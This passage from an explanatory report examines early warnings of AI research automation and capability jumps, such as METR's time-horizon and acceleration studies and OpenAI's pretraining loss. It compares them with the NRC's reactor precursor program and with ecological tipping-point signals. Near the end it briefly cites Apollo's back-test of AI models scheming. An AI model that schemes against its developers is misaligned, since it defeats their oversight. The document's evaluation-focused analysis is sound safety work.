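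Google's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They concern different companies, and METR measured how fast models were improving on well-defined tasks, whereas Google asked about the research process as a whole. A company's models could improve twice as fast on well-defined tasks while other parts of its research continued at the old pace.

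### Tasks that need judgement

Time horizons can give advance notice because they show models completing progressively longer tasks before those models can do a researcher's whole job. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR therefore added much longer tasks, and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

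A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Anthropic's staff had complained in February about a similar weakness, the model's lack of taste.

Models still score low on these tasks, so the tasks may be the best remaining precursors to full automation. They would have been poor precursors to the doubling in pace, which seems to have happened without models passing them. If judgement is the last skill that models gain, they could also pass these tasks too late to leave any lead time. Evaluators could reduce that risk by giving partial credit, for example for a design that a researcher could use after an hour of corrections.

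### Measuring the speed-up itself

Staff usually notice that AI is helping them before their company's models start improving faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. In the February survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic thought progress was steady at the time.

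Both could be true. Suppose half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments. If AI doubles coding speed, the project takes three-quarters as long, so research moves only 1.33 times as fast. The estimates could also be too high, and earlier surveys of Anthropic's heaviest users produced even larger ones. Staff estimates are an early indicator, but a developer who set an alert at "twice as productive" would have to expect false alarms.

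The best evidence on the overall pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the doubling. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowered the estimated speed-up to 1.4.

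A rival explanation is that Anthropic's models may simply have had a one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or so after OpenAI's did. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts that now includes a response to METR, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

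METR thinks other factors dominated in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. A one-off gain from reinforcement learning should leave progress steady at the new, faster rate, but if AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

Measuring speed mostly confirms what has already happened, because a change in slope is visible only after several new models. METR compared the recent pace with a period that ended in October 2025 and published its result 13 months after that period ended. The measurement gave little notice of the doubling, though it can still warn of a larger speed-up.

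The record is also hard for outsiders to use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't repeat its analysis.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Developers know a model's pretraining loss earlier than most other measures, at the end of the main training run and before reinforcement learning and release. In November 2026, OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on the same private sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the advantage that publishing them gave competitors.

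Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity restates loss as roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each token. Assuming natural logarithms, it fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it previously did in five years.

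The sevenfold figure doesn't show that AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated in a model that appeared around March 2026. If so, the figure compares a period of unusually slow progress with a period of catching up. gw does not claim to know that this is right but considers it the leading explanation until someone offers a better one.

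A large fall in loss suggests a more capable model, whether people or AI systems found the improvement. Who found it is less important to a developer preparing safeguards against stronger models, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether AI is automating research. Loss is therefore a better early warning of general capability than of automated research.

Even as a measure of general capability, pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149.

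The opposite discrepancy appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but two combined indices of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

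Another possibility is that loss is a leading indicator, and the capability scores will follow after OpenAI does more reinforcement learning on the improved base models. The next few releases should help to settle this. If the scores also start to climb faster, loss gave an early warning; otherwise, the improvement in predicting code mattered less than it seemed. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's loss curve, so researchers can look for the same pattern at a second company.

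## Precursor programs in nuclear safety and ecology

AI companies have issued early warnings for only a few years. Nuclear regulators have analysed precursors since 1979, and ecologists have spent about two decades testing statistical warnings of collapse in lakes, seas and animal populations. Both fields have enough experience to compare their warnings with what happened next.

### The origin of the reactor program

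In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, a study that estimated the risk of a reactor accident by tracing the chains of failures that could cause one. Critics attacked its calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but found some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's short history, *reactor safety study*. In 1978 they recommended applying the method to real events at working plants, including precursors to serious accidents.

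On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, which severely damaged the core. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important sources of risk. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979.

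A precursor in this program is a real event or fault, not a planned test, that brings a plant closer to core damage. Most precursors never lead to an accident.

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the program's first major report, covered 1969 to 1979. The NRC gave the resulting estimate as 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one case every two to six years. The Three Mile Island accident, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant and a cable fire contributed heavily to the estimate.

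### From an event to a probability

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. If something has disturbed the plant, such as an automatic shutdown or a power cut, analysts work out the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the core would be damaged, given that the event happened:

CCDP = Pr(core damage | event).

If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant normally has a 10-in-a-million chance of core damage per year, and a broken emergency generator raises this to 30 in a million. If the fault lasts three months, the increase is

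(30 − 10) × 0.25 = 5 in a million.

An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if its estimated probability of leading to core damage is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant one at one in 1,000. For events that disturb the plant, the NRC also calculates the probability of core damage if that plant permanently lost its normal means of removing heat. If this is above one in a million, it becomes the cut-off, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

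One example is a fire at the Waterford plant on 21 March 2024. A main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to half of the plant's safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. Too much feedwater then cooled the reactor, and the pressure fell far enough to set off an emergency signal. Operators reduced the flow by hand, and the fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

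The analysts took the shutdown and the loss of the second transformer as given, so these had a probability of one. They then used a computer model of the plant to find the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. If only two independent safeguards remained, and they failed three times and twice in 1,000 respectively, the chance of core damage would be

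1 × 0.003 × 0.002 = 6 in a million.

The real model combines many such chains of failures, and it also gave 6 in a million for Waterford, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Waterford's own cut-off is 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. Four months later, a power cut at the South Texas Project counted as one at only 4 in a million. The number of precursors is therefore a rough guide to risk, even in a field with agreed formulas.

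### What the yearly counts reveal

US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screeners set aside 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. An inspection revealed a tenth, for which the plant had filed no report.

The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program's history. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk and, on average, carried nearly 70 times as much risk as the others. Because precursors vary this much, a year with one could be far more worrying than a year with ten.

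A low total can also hide a problem with one kind of equipment. Over the last three years of the period, 16 precursors involved failures of emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year count on record.

Comparisons with the early years are less reliable. The NRC thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because screeners often left out a failure if backup equipment was still working. Until 1992 it also used simpler calculations, which may have made some events look more dangerous than they were. Google's changes to its capability levels also make comparisons over time less reliable, even though its record is much shorter.

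### Davis-Besse in 1977 and 2002

The closest precursor to the Three Mile Island accident occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, a false signal reduced the water supply to a steam generator. A relief valve opened nine times rapidly and then stuck open. The operators saw a rising water level on one instrument and cut back the emergency cooling, although the reactor was losing water through the valve. The core was unharmed because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

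At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators also misread the rising water level and cut back the cooling, but the reactor had been close to full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that both the manufacturer and the NRC had investigated the Davis-Besse event. Neither had told other plants how their operators should respond to such an event.

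The warning came in time and concerned the same mistake that later led to disaster, but the response to it failed. Even if the precursor program had existed then, its ratings alone probably wouldn't have drawn attention to the event. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at Davis-Besse at one in 1,000, barely enough to count as significant. Of the 36 significant precursors it lists from before Three Mile Island, 29 have a higher rating. The highest is 40%, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry that an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

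A probability of core damage measures how close one plant came to an accident. It doesn't measure how likely the event is to happen at other plants, or how easily a new instruction to operators could prevent a repeat. Davis-Besse deserved attention mainly because of those two factors.

In 2002, inspectors at the same plant found cracked nozzles and severe corrosion in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's analysis also covered the possibility that debris would clog the emergency cooling system and damage its pumps. Nothing had yet broken open, but the NRC calculated that together these faults had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. As of July 2024, this was the most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list.

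That rating is alarming, but it came after the discovery. A program that analyses reported events can measure how serious a fault was and help other plants look for the same fault, but it can't warn of one that nobody has noticed.

### Why a system slows down near a tipping point

Ecologists rarely have a detailed model of how the parts of an ecosystem interact, so they have looked instead for a general sign that it is approaching a tipping point, beyond which it changes abruptly to a different state. For example, a clear lake might turn murky, or a fish stock might collapse.

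The best-known sign is critical slowing down. As Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the forces that return a system to normal after a disturbance weaken as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. Each recovery therefore takes longer. A simple model of the system's distance from its normal state, x, is

x(next) = a × x(now) + a random shock.

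Here a is the lag-one autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. As recovery slows, a rises towards 1. The variance V, a measure of how widely the values fluctuate, rises too. If each shock has a variance of 1, then in the long run

V = a²V + 1, so V = 1 / (1 − a²).

| Autocorrelation (a) | Share of a disturbance left after five steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
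| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.25 |

The idea was attractive because an ecologist can estimate both quantities from a series of measurements without knowing how the system works. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in an influential review that such signals might warn of sudden changes in many complex systems, from ecosystems to the climate.

Experiments gave the theory some support. When researchers worsened the living conditions of laboratory populations or changed the number of predators in whole lakes, variance and autocorrelation rose before the systems changed abruptly. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* lists these successes along with others in records of past climate.

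The experimenters had pushed their systems gradually towards a change, which is when the theory predicts a warning. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes three kinds of change that may come without one: a large outside shock, a chance fluctuation that pushes the system into a different state, and a change in conditions too fast for any trend to appear. For example, a sudden increase in fishing could destroy a stock whose numbers had looked stable.

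Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual signals can be absent in fairly simple model ecosystems, even when the system approaches a catastrophic transition gradually. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, found that whole classes of system always produce the signals without ever having such a transition.

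### The mistake of studying only collapses

Many early studies tested the signals on historical cases already known to have ended in collapse, which can make a poor signal look good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lakes collapse, and 40 of those 50 show the signal first. A researcher who studies only the collapsed lakes will report a success rate of 80%. But if 380 of the 950 healthy lakes also show the signal, only 40 of the 420 lakes with the signal collapse, or fewer than one in ten.

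Choosing cases by their outcome can also create a signal without any underlying decline. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrated this. The title refers to a California trial in which an expert put the chance that a random person would match a witness's description at less than one in 12 million. The lower courts convicted, but in a city of millions several innocent people might match, so a match doesn't make guilt nearly certain.

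For their own test, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a certain level. They kept conditions constant throughout, so there was no approaching tipping point to warn of. Still, 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. When the researchers looked back at those 266, they found that variance and autocorrelation had tended to rise before the collapse, more than in the simulations as a whole.

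This happens because a population that dies out by chance must first go through a rapid run of losses. During that run, each value is close to the last one and far from the average, which raises both measures.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because at the moment of the warning the populations were still likely to recover and nothing about their environment had changed that a manager could put right. When they fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the same 266 cases, it did not falsely detect a decline in any of them. They point out that experiments avoid the bias if researchers analyze every copy of the system, including the ones that survive.

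### The signals in long-term records

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, carried out a much broader test. They used 126 series of population counts from British lakes and the North Sea, covering 55 groups of organisms from plankton to seabirds. They looked for turning points in each series and checked whether a significant rise in variance or autocorrelation had come first. Their published percentages imply roughly these counts:

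| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by a turning point | 16 | 19 |
| Warnings with no turning point | 90 | 72 |
| Turning points with no warning | 64 | 61 |

Only about 15% of the warnings from variance were correct, and they preceded a fifth of the turning points. Autocorrelation did slightly better, at 21% and 24%. The two measures disagreed in 43% of the series.

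A turning point in a population count is not necessarily a tipping point for the ecosystem, so the theory might not predict a warning. This could explain some of the misses, but it less easily explains the false alarms, which were even more common.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) addressed this objection by first sorting changes in nine lakes by type. Few looked like true tipping points, and most indicators still did no better than chance. A machine-learning model flagged 92% of the monthly series that were approaching a tipping point, but correctly classified only 20% of the others. In a sample of 44 series with an approaching tipping point and 242 without, those rates would produce about 40 correct warnings and 194 false alarms. With its data scaled differently, the same model had the opposite fault and detected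 only 12% of the approaching tipping points.

The newest test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), compared five honeybee hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. It scored each signal on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32, autocorrelation 0.48 and average temperature 0.57. Average temperature reached 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes.

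Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, but a simulation in the same study suggests why the signals performed badly. In a model colony approaching a tipping point, variance and autocorrelation gave a statistically reliable warning only after about 1,600 days of data. Mites can destroy a real colony within one or two years, so even if the theory is correct, the warning can come too late to help the beekeeper.

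Scheffer has also become more cautious. Resource (2017) reported his view that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part, though researchers can measure whether a system is losing its ability to recover. He now prefers the term "indicators of resilience" to "early warning signals".

### How AI precursor tasks compare

Like reactor analysts, AI evaluators can split a harmful process into steps and set a cut-off in advance. But reactor analysts know how the parts of a plant connect, and they can estimate failure rates from decades of operation at many similar reactors. AI evaluators have no comparable diagram of a model's abilities. They have only a few generations of models to learn from, and the next model may complete the process without the step they tested.

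The evidence for AI precursors is closer to that in ecology than to that in nuclear safety. Developers expect a general pattern, in which easier skills come first, but they have seen few threshold capabilities arrive. Like ecologists, they may be tempted to look back only from the capabilities that did arrive. Because most scores rise as models improve, almost any earlier test would then seem to have given a warning. Apollo's back-test for scheming was a fairer check because it included models that rarely schemed, just as the bee study included hives that survived.

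AI evaluators can run the same task hundreds of times, retest older models and, at small scale, train many copies to see which ones gain a skill, whereas ecologists usually have only the record of a single lake. Evaluators could therefore measure the error rates of their alerts much faster than ecologists did.

Reactor precursors are also easier for outsiders to learn from. The NRC publishes its finished analyses, including detailed ones of events that turned out not to be precursors. Google, by contrast, did not publish the analysis it used to clear Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so another developer with a similar model would have little help deciding how to respond to its own alert.
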